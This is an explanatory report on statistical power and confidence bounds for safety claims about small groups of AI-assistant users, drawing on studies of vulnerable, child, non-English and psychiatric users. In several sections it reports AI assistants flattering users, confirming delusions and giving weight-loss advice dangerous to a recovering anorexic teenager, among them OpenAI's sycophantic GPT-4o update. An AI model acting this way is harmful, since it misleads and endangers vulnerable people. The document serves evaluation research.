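# Statistical power for safety claims about small groups of users

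## How an overall safety score hides a small group

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude test them for harmful behaviour before and after release. In a typical test, the developer gives the assistant a set of prompts, a person or a second AI model decides whether each response is a failure, and the developer reports the share that passed. Depending on the test, a failure might be a wrong drug dose or agreement with a user's delusion.

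The share that passed is an average in which some users carry almost no weight. People in a mental health crisis and speakers of little-tested languages may make up a tiny part of the traffic, yet a bad answer can harm them seriously. A system can fail such a group often and still get an excellent score. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how these models handle rare material, argues that single aggregate figures conceal such failures and that industry leaderboards rarely break their results down. Safety tests also tend to rely on aggregate figures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions, typically with no statement of uncertainty.

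The statistical question is how much evidence a developer needs before claiming that a system is safe for a small group of users, and what to do when the developer can't get that much.

### The arithmetic of the average

A *subgroup* is a part of the user population that shares a trait, such as being a teenager, or a state that may change, such as being suicidal. *Prevalence* is the share of users, conversations or messages that belong to a subgroup. If 1,000 conversations in a million come from people in crisis, the prevalence is 0.1%. The *harm rate* is the share of responses, conversations or users in which the system's behaviour counts as a failure. If the system fails in 200 of those 1,000 conversations, the subgroup's harm rate is 20%.

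If the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone, the overall harm rate H is the sum of each group's prevalence p times its harm rate h:

H = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₖhₖ

Suppose we apply the formula to an assistant that handles 1,000,000 conversations. One in a thousand comes from a small group with a harm rate of 20%, and the harm rate for everyone else is 0.2%.

| | Conversations | Harm rate | Failures |
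|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 0.2% | 1,998 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.22% | 2,198 |

The assistant's overall safe rate is 99.78%. If the group were as safe as everyone else, the rate would be 99.80%, so a hundredfold difference in harm changes the overall rate by only 0.02 percentage points. An assistant that failed the group in every conversation would still have an overall rate of 99.70%.

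The formula also gives an upper limit on the group's harm rate, which is H divided by p if every failure falls on the group. With H at 0.22% and p at 0.1%, that ratio is above one, so the overall score doesn't rule out any harm rate for the group, even 100%. To guarantee a group rate below 1% from the overall figure alone, H would have to be below 0.001%, or one failure in 100,000 conversations.

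Comparing two versions of a system by their averages can mislead in the same way. Suppose an update doubles the group's harm rate to 40% and halves everyone else's to 0.1%. Total failures drop from 2,198 to 1,399 and the safe rate rises to 99.86%, so the update looks like an improvement.

Real traffic is uneven in this way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe level of it, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. These are topics, not subgroups of users, but the same formula applies: the many software conversations pull the average far below the rate for conversations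 about relationships and lifestyle.

### What a random test would find

A developer who cannot grade a million conversations might grade a random sample of 10,000. In the invented example, about ten of them would come from the small group, though chance could easily make that four or seventeen. About two of the ten would be failures. The whole sample would contain about 22 failures, compared with about 20 if the system were equally safe for everyone.

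Statisticians use a *confidence interval*, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, to express how much a sample of, say, ten conversations can show. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016% to 0.021%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% describes the method. Over many valid uses, 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true value. This doesn't mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, although that is the most natural reading. A use is valid only if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. If the grader misses half the failures, the interval will be just as narrow but in the wrong place.

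A safety claim usually needs only the *upper bound*, which is the highest harm rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level (here one-sided 95%). If two of the ten conversations from the group were failures, the upper bound would be 51%. If none were, it would still be 26%, because a system that fails in 26% of conversations gets through ten without a failure about one time in twenty.

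A *false alarm* is a verdict that something is wrong when nothing is. *Power* is the probability that a planned test reaches the right conclusion when a stated harm rate or difference is real. Suppose the developer decides to investigate if the 10,000 conversations contain 29 or more failures. When the small group is as safe as everyone else, this rule raises a false alarm about 3% of the time. When the group's harm rate is 20%, it leads to an investigation about 9% of the time, so its power is about 9% and the developer would usually miss the problem.

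*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends that researchers comparing systems calculate beforehand how many cases they need to detect a difference that matters. The calculation should come first because, as Greenland and colleagues point out, power is for planning a study and cannot replace an interval estimate once the results are in.

### Messages, conversations and users

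A harm rate means little until the developer names the unit. The same behaviour can look rare by one count and common by another.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had donated their histories. An AI judge rated between 20.6% and 26.3% of the conversations high-risk, depending on the country, but between 51.6% and 61.7% of users had at least one high-risk conversation. The participants were paid crowdworkers and no clinician scored the answers, so neither set of figures is a national estimate, but these weaknesses do not explain the gap between them. The share of users is higher because one person can have many conversations. The rate for conversations can likewise exceed the rate for messages, because each conversation received the score of its worst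 message and a longer conversation has more chances to fail.

The share of conversations that fail does not determine the share of users who experience a failure. Suppose every user of a service has 20 conversations and 1% of all conversations fail. If failures are independent, about 18% of users experience at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). If failures are concentrated in as few users as possible, the figure is 1%, and if no user experiences more than one, it is 20%. A developer can learn how failures are distributed only by linking conversations to users, which privacy rules often forbid. Sharma and colleagues, for example, could see only single conversations, so they could not give rates per user. A rate per user also needs a time window, because the share of people who have ever experienced a failure can only grow.

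Prevalence also depends on whether one counts users or messages. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users but 0.03% of messages. A tester who samples messages at random will therefore find these signs several times less often than the share of users suggests.

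Content platforms ran into this problem earlier. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest counts harmful material by views, because an item posted once may reach many people or nobody. The paper calls the result "prevalence"; this report calls it a harm rate per view. For a chat assistant, the harm rate per response is the easiest to test, but the rate per user is closest to what a worried parent wants to know. A developer who presents the rate per response as if it were the rate per user can make a system look much safer than it is.

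### Three different claims

"It is safe for vulnerable users" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

To show directly that one group's harm rate is below a limit, a developer needs enough cases from that group to bring the upper bound on its rate under the limit. With a limit of 1%, the ten conversations in the example are far too few. The other 9,990 help only if the developer assumes something about how the groups resemble each other.

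"This group fares no worse than others" is a claim about a difference, so it can be true of a system that harms everybody equally and false where the group is well within the limit, say at 0.4% when everyone else is at 0.1%. The usual mistake is to find no statistically significant difference and conclude that there is none. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain that a small or noisy sample can give this result whether or not a difference exists. In the invented example, a group with a 20% harm rate would show no failures in ten conversations about 11% of the time. Tomek and colleagues recommend that researchers first fix a margin, the largest difference they are willing to call negligible, and then test whether the data exclude anything bigger. For the claim "no worse", only the unfavourable direction needs testing. The mistake is an old one in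 medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a methods paper on comparing rural and referral facilities, cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s in which 59 had claimed equivalence based on a non-significant test.

Once a margin is set, someone still has to decide who bears the burden of proof. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a test that assumes a group's disparity is within tolerance and rejects that assumption only when there is strong evidence against it. This suits an auditor who wants to prove a violation, but it would be a poor test of a developer's safety claim, because a group with ten cases will nearly always "pass".

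The claim "no group exceeds the limit" covers many groups at once, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of groups. If a developer computes separate 95% upper bounds for 20 groups from independent data, the chance that at least one lies below the true rate can reach 64%. The opposite error also occurs, because among many groups, one will look bad by luck. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes both problems and warns that equal results across a few groups do not rule out large gaps in smaller ones. It proposes simultaneous bounds, which all hold together with the stated confidence.

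### Groups that nobody named

All three claims depend on a list of groups. A developer can list "minors" or "users in crisis" before testing starts, but the people a system fails may share a trait that nobody thought to include.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model's overall score was 0.87, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. It did worst on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk, but the overall score hid this because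 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

A demographic breakdown would probably not have revealed the group "patients without a drain". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that a list drawn up in advance is limited by its author's foresight, while reviewing errors afterwards depends on the reviewer spotting a pattern. They also tried automatic clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar cases and the analyst looks for clusters with many errors. This worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one. On a second set of X-rays, of bones and joints, it separated little of interest.

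*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) automatically identified clusters of chest X-rays on which a model's accuracy was under 60%, compared with around 90% for most clusters. Splitting the same images by age, sex and other recorded attributes revealed no group with accuracy that low. These clusters need to be interpreted with caution, because the method sorts cases partly by the model's own predictions. One cluster of skin images, with 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, had an accuracy of 5%, so the model must have classified nearly all the harmless lesions as malignant. The cluster may represent a real type of lesion, or it may be little more than a collection of the model's false positives. Someone still has to investigate each cluster to work out who is in it.

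Of the AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% covered only known risks that their makers had specified in advance. Leaving a behaviour out of the tests can do the same damage as leaving out a group of users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but no pre-release test tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the trial instead, and began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

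## Evidence that risk is concentrated in some users and conversations

In the worked example, the assistant failed a small group a hundred times as often as everyone else, but that ratio was invented. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to measure how unequal the risk is in practice. The risk can be unequal for two reasons. An assistant may behave worse towards some users, for instance by refusing a dangerous request in English but fulfilling it in Swahili. It may also give everyone the same answer when that answer is harmless to most people but dangerous for a few.

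### The same answer, graded for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, held each answer fixed and changed only what the grader knew about the user. They used a language model to turn 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance into plain questions, and kept 48, six for each of eight themes such as debt or weight management. The questions contained no personal details. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered them.

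People with a postgraduate degree and self-reported experience in healthcare or financial advising wrote the user profiles. They invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and filled in 14 details for each, including income, debt, health and family situation. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made each other worse. The researchers kept three profiles for each vulnerability level in each theme, 72 in all.

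The grader was another model, OpenAI's o3. It scored each answer once for a generic user and again with a profile in view. Both times it rated how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the answer guarded against it, and combined these into a score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The average scores were:

| Advice and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
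|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe", so each model's advice looked safe for a generic user but somewhat unsafe for a highly vulnerable one. For users of medium vulnerability, financial advice scored only slightly lower than it did without a profile, and for Gemini the difference was not statistically significant.

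One of the profiles describes a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended a calorie deficit and weighing oneself once or twice a week, both of which can trigger a relapse. Only at the end did it advise people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional. The grader scored the answer 5 for a generic user and 2 or 3 for the girl.

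The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The prompt containing the profile also allowed the grader to score highly vulnerable users one point lower than the scoring rules suggested, and users of low vulnerability one point higher. Highly vulnerable users' scores fell by 1.8 to 2.2 points, so if the grader took off the full point every time, the instruction would account for all but 0.8 to 1.2 points of the drop. Scores for users of low vulnerability rose by at most 0.7 points, which could be entirely due to the instruction. Kempermann and colleagues also did not validate o3's scores against those of human experts, and they urge others to do so before making definitive claims about a particular model.

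The study doesn't give a harm rate because it reports average scores rather than the share of answers that fail, nobody acted on the advice, and the profiles are not a sample of real users. It does show a weakness in how others measure harm rates. A grader who sees only the question and the answer must give the same answer the same score for both groups, even if it would affect them differently.

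### When the model knows who is asking

Real users often say something about themselves, which might lead the model to give safer advice. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five details from the profile to each question. They chose the details using two rankings for each theme. Ten professionals ranked the details by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 details for health and 3.75 for finance, and the choice of list made no significant difference to the scores.

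Disclosure helped highly vulnerable users most, but their scores rose only from about 3 to almost 4. Adding five details to the question shrank the gap between Claude's scores with and without the full profile from 1.74 to 0.89 points for finance and from 2.22 to 1.44 for health. The remaining gap in finance is smaller than the one point that the grader was free to deduct, so the evidence that disclosure is not enough is stronger for health. The users' ranking reflects what people say they would disclose, which may differ from what they type when they are worried.

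*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) found a larger effect from signs that the user is a child. It put 500 questions that a child might ask to 13 models, and a model grader scored the answers from 1 to 5 on their suitability for children aged 7 to 11. The models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 when nothing in the question suggested a child. Wording that hinted at a child raised scores by 0.89 points on average. Telling the model that it was talking to a child aged 7 to 11 raised them by 1.67, and every model then scored above 3.8. This instruction named the same age range that the grader used, so the result shows what a model can do under ideal conditions. Many of the answers given without a hint may have been suitable for an adult, so their low scores do not mean that the models misbehaved.

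Models may be less safe for younger children than for older ones. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) simulated 1,200 turns of conversation with children across four models and found an average safety score of 0.715 for ages 6 to 8, compared with 0.797 for ages 9 to 11. This composite score does not translate into a share of failures.

The choice of model can matter far more than that. *CAREBench* (2026), a set of child-safety prompts, produced failure rates from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, so a "harm rate for children" is only meaningful for a specific system. The prompts were also written to probe for risks to children, and rates in children's everyday conversations could be very different.

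### Languages

The assistant's own behaviour changes with the language of the conversation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from several countries. They tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. A model graded the responses, and human annotators made the final judgement. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, including in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese, but every language was within about 10–15% of the English result. The figures come from a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators.

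*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a sharper contrast in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. On 75 harmful requests, the model gave no unsafe responses in English and between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 35 in 375 (9.3%) across the five languages. The model is probably safer in English, but the result doesn't show that it is safe, because zero failures in 75 cases are consistent with a harm rate of up to 3.9% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/75)). Software translated the requests and another model labelled the responses. The study's most striking figure, a 24% failure rate on one type of request in Yoruba, comes from six responses labelled unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker had checked.

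Arif and colleagues translated their set of children's questions into three languages. Scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in English, but scores in Hindi were not significantly different. The Hindi result is an average over 13 models, and several of the smaller ones did much worse in Hindi than in English, so the average would not help a parent whose child uses one of them. Several of the stronger models, by contrast, did at least as well in Urdu as in English.

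### Psychiatric conditions

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared how chatbots behaved with simulated users who had different psychiatric vulnerabilities. A language model played a user with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, who pursued one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or help with a risky plan. The study ran each of the 30 combinations of vulnerability and aim three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The simulated user tried to provoke a failure and stopped when it succeeded or after ten exchanges. A second model then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

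Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for OCD. Simulated healthy adults with the same six aims received significantly less concerning responses than the vulnerable users. Responses also became more concerning as conversations went on, most rapidly for psychosis and mania, so a test that stops after one response would understate the differences.

One chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, behaved much the same with every kind of user. It averaged 1.02, close to the lowest possible score, while the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Because Claude models had also played the user and graded the responses, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.9, which is still low, but the change shows how much a score can depend on which models are used for testing.

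These scores were checked against clinicians' ratings, unlike o3's scores in the study of health and financial advice. Twenty-seven clinicians provided 488 ratings, which correlated with the model grader's at 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. Two clinicians rating the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The grader agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was limited in both cases. A harm rate for these users would therefore depend heavily on which clinician decided what counted as harm.

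Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest reading their results as a "risk floor", since a few dozen simulated profiles cannot capture the variety of real patients. But the failure rate could well be lower in ordinary use, because their simulated users were pushing for a failure and real users mostly aren't. The researchers also tested the models through developer interfaces, without the extra safeguards that a consumer product may have.

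### Rare conversations in real traffic

Only real traffic can show how often risky conversations occur. Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used Clio, a tool in which models read the conversations and researchers see only aggregate results and summaries.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of disempowerment potential: distorting the user's view of reality, making value judgments for the user, and taking over the user's decisions and actions. It used the same scale for conditions that might make harm more likely, including the user's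 vulnerability. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that harm had occurred. Finally, the pipeline grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

Severe reality distortion potential, such as an assistant confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300, or roughly 5,000. The vulnerable group is larger if it includes moderate cases. The summaries of vulnerability drew on 31,222 conversations rated moderate or severe, about 2% of the sample and six times the share rated severe. All these counts of vulnerability leave out vulnerable people who gave no sign of it in the conversation.

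Moderate or severe potential was not limited to conversations on relationships and lifestyle. It also appeared in roughly 5% of those on healthcare and 5% of those on society and culture, and it became more common as the user's vulnerability grew more severe. This trend is the most direct evidence from real use that risk is concentrated in vulnerable users. However, the same model judged both vulnerability and potential from the same transcript, so a tendency to read emotional conversations as alarming would inflate the link between them.

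To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, 350 labels in total. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same level in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is weaker support for the headline rates, because they depend on the boundary between moderate and severe, and a conversation that the person rated moderate and the model rated severe still counts as agreement. In a separate test, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classification rated moderate or severe on any scale, so prevalence estimates need to correct for this loss.

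### Potential harm and actual harm

A transcript rarely shows whether potential harm became actual harm, because that depends on what the user really values and does afterwards. Sharma and colleagues counted harm as "actualized" only if the conversation contained evidence of it. For example, some users described acting on a conspiracy theory that the assistant had endorsed, and others had sent a message it wrote for them and came back to say they regretted it. Actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), and the rate for actions was 0.018%, as noted earlier. The researchers found no actualized distortion of value judgments, but they had no confirmed example on which to test the classifier.

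They think these figures are probably lower bounds. People may never realise they were misled, and most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended. Others may regret what they did but never return to tell the assistant.

This argument accounts for missed cases but not for false detections, which push the estimate up. The summaries of reality distortion drew on 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential, and 0.048% of the whole sample is about 720 conversations. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in ten of those 7,200 could therefore produce the entire figure. Sharma and colleagues argue that they would have noticed so many false detections while developing the classifier. That is plausible, but they tested it on only a handful of confirmed cases, too few to estimate its error rate precisely. The true rate is probably higher than 0.048%,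 but this is not certain.

The rates also come from one assistant in one week. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not determine why. Users in that sample gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so a developer who relies on user ratings to find this kind of harm may count the worst conversations as successes.

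### Harm in medical records

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that clinicians had noticed. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 in the records of 215,712 patients who had received behavioural health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. After a keyword search and manual review, they identified 28 patients (0.013% of the total) with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis.

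Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients (18%) whose notes mentioned only neutral use, such as looking up recipes. If this pattern holds elsewhere, it is a problem for any safeguard that relies on users disclosing a diagnosis, because people in a first episode often don't have one yet.

The researchers found no significant differences in clinical history, but the groups were too small to rule them out. Of the patients harmed, 57% had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, compared with 82% of the neutral group, and 18% had attempted suicide, compared with 41%.

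The 0.013% is not a harm rate for chatbot users, because many of the 215,712 patients may never have used a chatbot, and the count includes only cases in which a clinician asked or heard about chatbot use and recorded it. Bergson and colleagues note that their figure is close to OpenAI's 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the similarity means little. Theirs is the share of patients with documented harm over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of messages that suggest symptoms, whether or not ChatGPT responded well.

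## How many tests it takes to bound a harm rate

The small Llama model described above gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, yet its harm rate on such requests could still be 3.9%. A developer who wants to rule out a rate above 1% needs more than 75 requests, even if the model answers every one safely. The developer can work out how many are enough with a short calculation before testing begins.

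### When no case fails

Suppose a system causes harm in a share h of its conversations with a certain group, and the developer tests a random sample of n of them. If the conversations are independent, the probability that none of them causes harm is (1 − h)ⁿ. With a harm rate of 5% and 20 conversations, that probability is 36%, so finding no harm in 20 conversations could not rule out a rate of 5%.

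The upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean result would be just improbable enough to count as evidence. At 95% confidence, that means a probability of 5%. Setting (1 − h)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for h gives:

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small h the logarithm of 1 − h is very close to −h, so the bound is close to 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought to doctors' attention in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, but only for more than 30 cases, because it is too pessimistic below that. For ten cases it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

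Solving for n instead gives the number of cases a developer needs:

| Harm rate to rule out | Cases needed if none fails | By the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

Kaur (2026) gets the same numbers in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many cases. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% adds fewer cases, increasing the first figure from 299 to 459.

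A *zero-failure test* supports a safety claim only if a preset number of cases produces no failures. Few public test sets are large enough for a strict zero-failure test. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sets researchers commonly use to test resistance to harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts. If no failures occur, the upper bound on the harm rate is 3.0% for 100 prompts and 0.6% for 500. If only 30 of the prompts concern teenagers, the bound for teenagers is 9.5%.

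The formula assumes that the tested cases are a random sample of the cases the claim is about, and constructed tests usually aren't. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular collections of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries. The collected prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't tell us how well the collections represent real attacks. But finding no harm in one kind of case doesn't limit the harm rate for another kind unless there is reason to think the two are linked.

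The formula also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader misses half of all failures, the developer needs 598 clean cases to rule out a rate of 1%, not 299. If the grader wrongly fails 0.5% of good responses, a flawless system passes all 299 cases only 22% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a correction in which people label a small sample, and the developer uses it to estimate both kinds of grader error and adjust the pass mark.

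### When some cases fail

With k failures in n cases, the developer asks how probable it was to see k failures or fewer. The upper bound is the harm rate h at which that probability is 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) hⁱ (1 − h)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases fail. Statisticians call the solution the exact or Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which spreadsheets can compute. With k = 0, it reduces to the formula for a clean result.

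*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) includes a short proof that the bound holds. A low count of failures becomes less probable as the true harm rate rises. The bound can therefore fall below the true rate only when the count is so low that its chance of occurring was less than 5%.

In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 failures in 360 safety cases, or 3.6%, with an exact two-sided 95% interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. Claude answered 90 of those cases and failed three, or 3.3%, with an interval from 0.69% to 9.43%. The upper end of each interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound, which is stricter than the 95% bound a safety claim usually needs. The one-sided 95% bounds are 5.7% for all the cases and 8.4% for Claude's. Claude's bound is higher even though its observed rate is slightly lower, because it rests on a quarter of the cases.

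A developer who expects an occasional failure can allow for it in advance. To rule out a rate of 1%, a test needs 473 cases if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. Makers of electronic parts have long used the same arithmetic. To show a failure rate of 1% per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence, the US military standard *MIL-STD-690D* requires about 299,000 hours of testing with no failures, 474,000 with one or 629,000 with two.

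The developer has to choose how many failures to allow before testing. Under a reliability standard from ASTM, a standards organisation, the test plan sets both the sample size and the maximum number of failures based on the stated requirement and confidence. Suppose a developer instead plans to run 299 cases without a failure, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 cases in total, hoping to see no more. A system with a harm rate of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the developer would also extend the test to 628 cases after a second failure, that probability rises to 9.3%.

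Repairing the system and rerunning the same cases is worse, because the developer has then fitted the system to those cases. A second run with no harms shows that the repair worked on them but gives little evidence about the rest of the group.

### Error bars with no width

Many AI evaluations use a simpler interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for pass/fail scores. If s is the observed share of failures among n cases, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of s. When no case fails, s and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the developer tested five cases or 5,000.

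The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Miller presents the formula for evaluations with many questions, but the number needed depends on how rare failures are. A thousand cases are too few if only one failure is expected. Medical researchers knew this problem well. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned that the common approximations cannot be applied to a study that observed no adverse events.

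*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. That average covers true scores drawn evenly from 0% to 100%, but safety tests deal with rates near zero. If the true harm rate is 1%, about 37% of 100-case tests show no failures. Each of those tests produces a zero-width interval that misses the true rate, so the intervals contain it only about 63% of the time.

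Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that keeps a sensible width when no test fails. They consider the exact interval too wide in practice. For a safety claim, though, the exact bound seems the better choice. With the one-sided 95% Wilson bound, a developer could rule out a 1% harm rate after 268 cases without a failure, but a system with a harm rate of exactly 1% would pass all 268 cases 6.8% of the time. The Wilson bound needs 31 fewer cases than the exact bound because it provides less than the nominal 95% confidence.

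*Certified by Abstention* (2026) points out that the binomial test behind the exact bound is the most powerful one possible at its error rate, among tests that add no randomness of their own. A developer who wants to use fewer cases therefore has to bring in further information or assumptions.

### How often a safe system passes

A zero-failure test guards against approving an unsafe system. It is much less good at approving a safe one. The binomial formula gives the probability of passing for several tests of a 1% limit:

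| Cases and failures allowed | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299, none | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473, one | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628, two | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 1,941, twelve | 5% | 82% | over 99% |

The first column shows the risk of approving a system whose harm rate is exactly at the limit. The other two columns show the power of each test. A system with half the permitted harm rate fails the 299-case test nearly four times out of five. To pass it 80% of the time, a system needs a true harm rate no higher than about 0.075%, a thirteenth of the limit.

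Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a system exceeds the limit. One failure in 299 cases gives an observed rate of 0.33% and an upper bound of 1.6%. The developer has not shown that the rate is below 1%, but has no reason to think it is above 1%.

The right test depends on how safe the developer believes the system is. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 473 cases that allows one failure will usually be enough. If it is 0.5%, a developer who wants at least 80% power needs about 1,940 cases, more than six times as many as the zero-failure test requires. A small group may not be able to supply that many. Comparing the group with other users is a separate task and generally takes even more cases.

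Under a stricter limit of 0.1%, a system with a harm rate of 0.5% is five times over the limit, so its 22% chance of showing no failures in 299 cases is a chance of false reassurance. Kaur does the same calculation for existing test sets and finds that a system with a harm rate of 0.1% would show no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. On the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined, with 2,100 questions, the figure is 12.2%.

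### From cases to users

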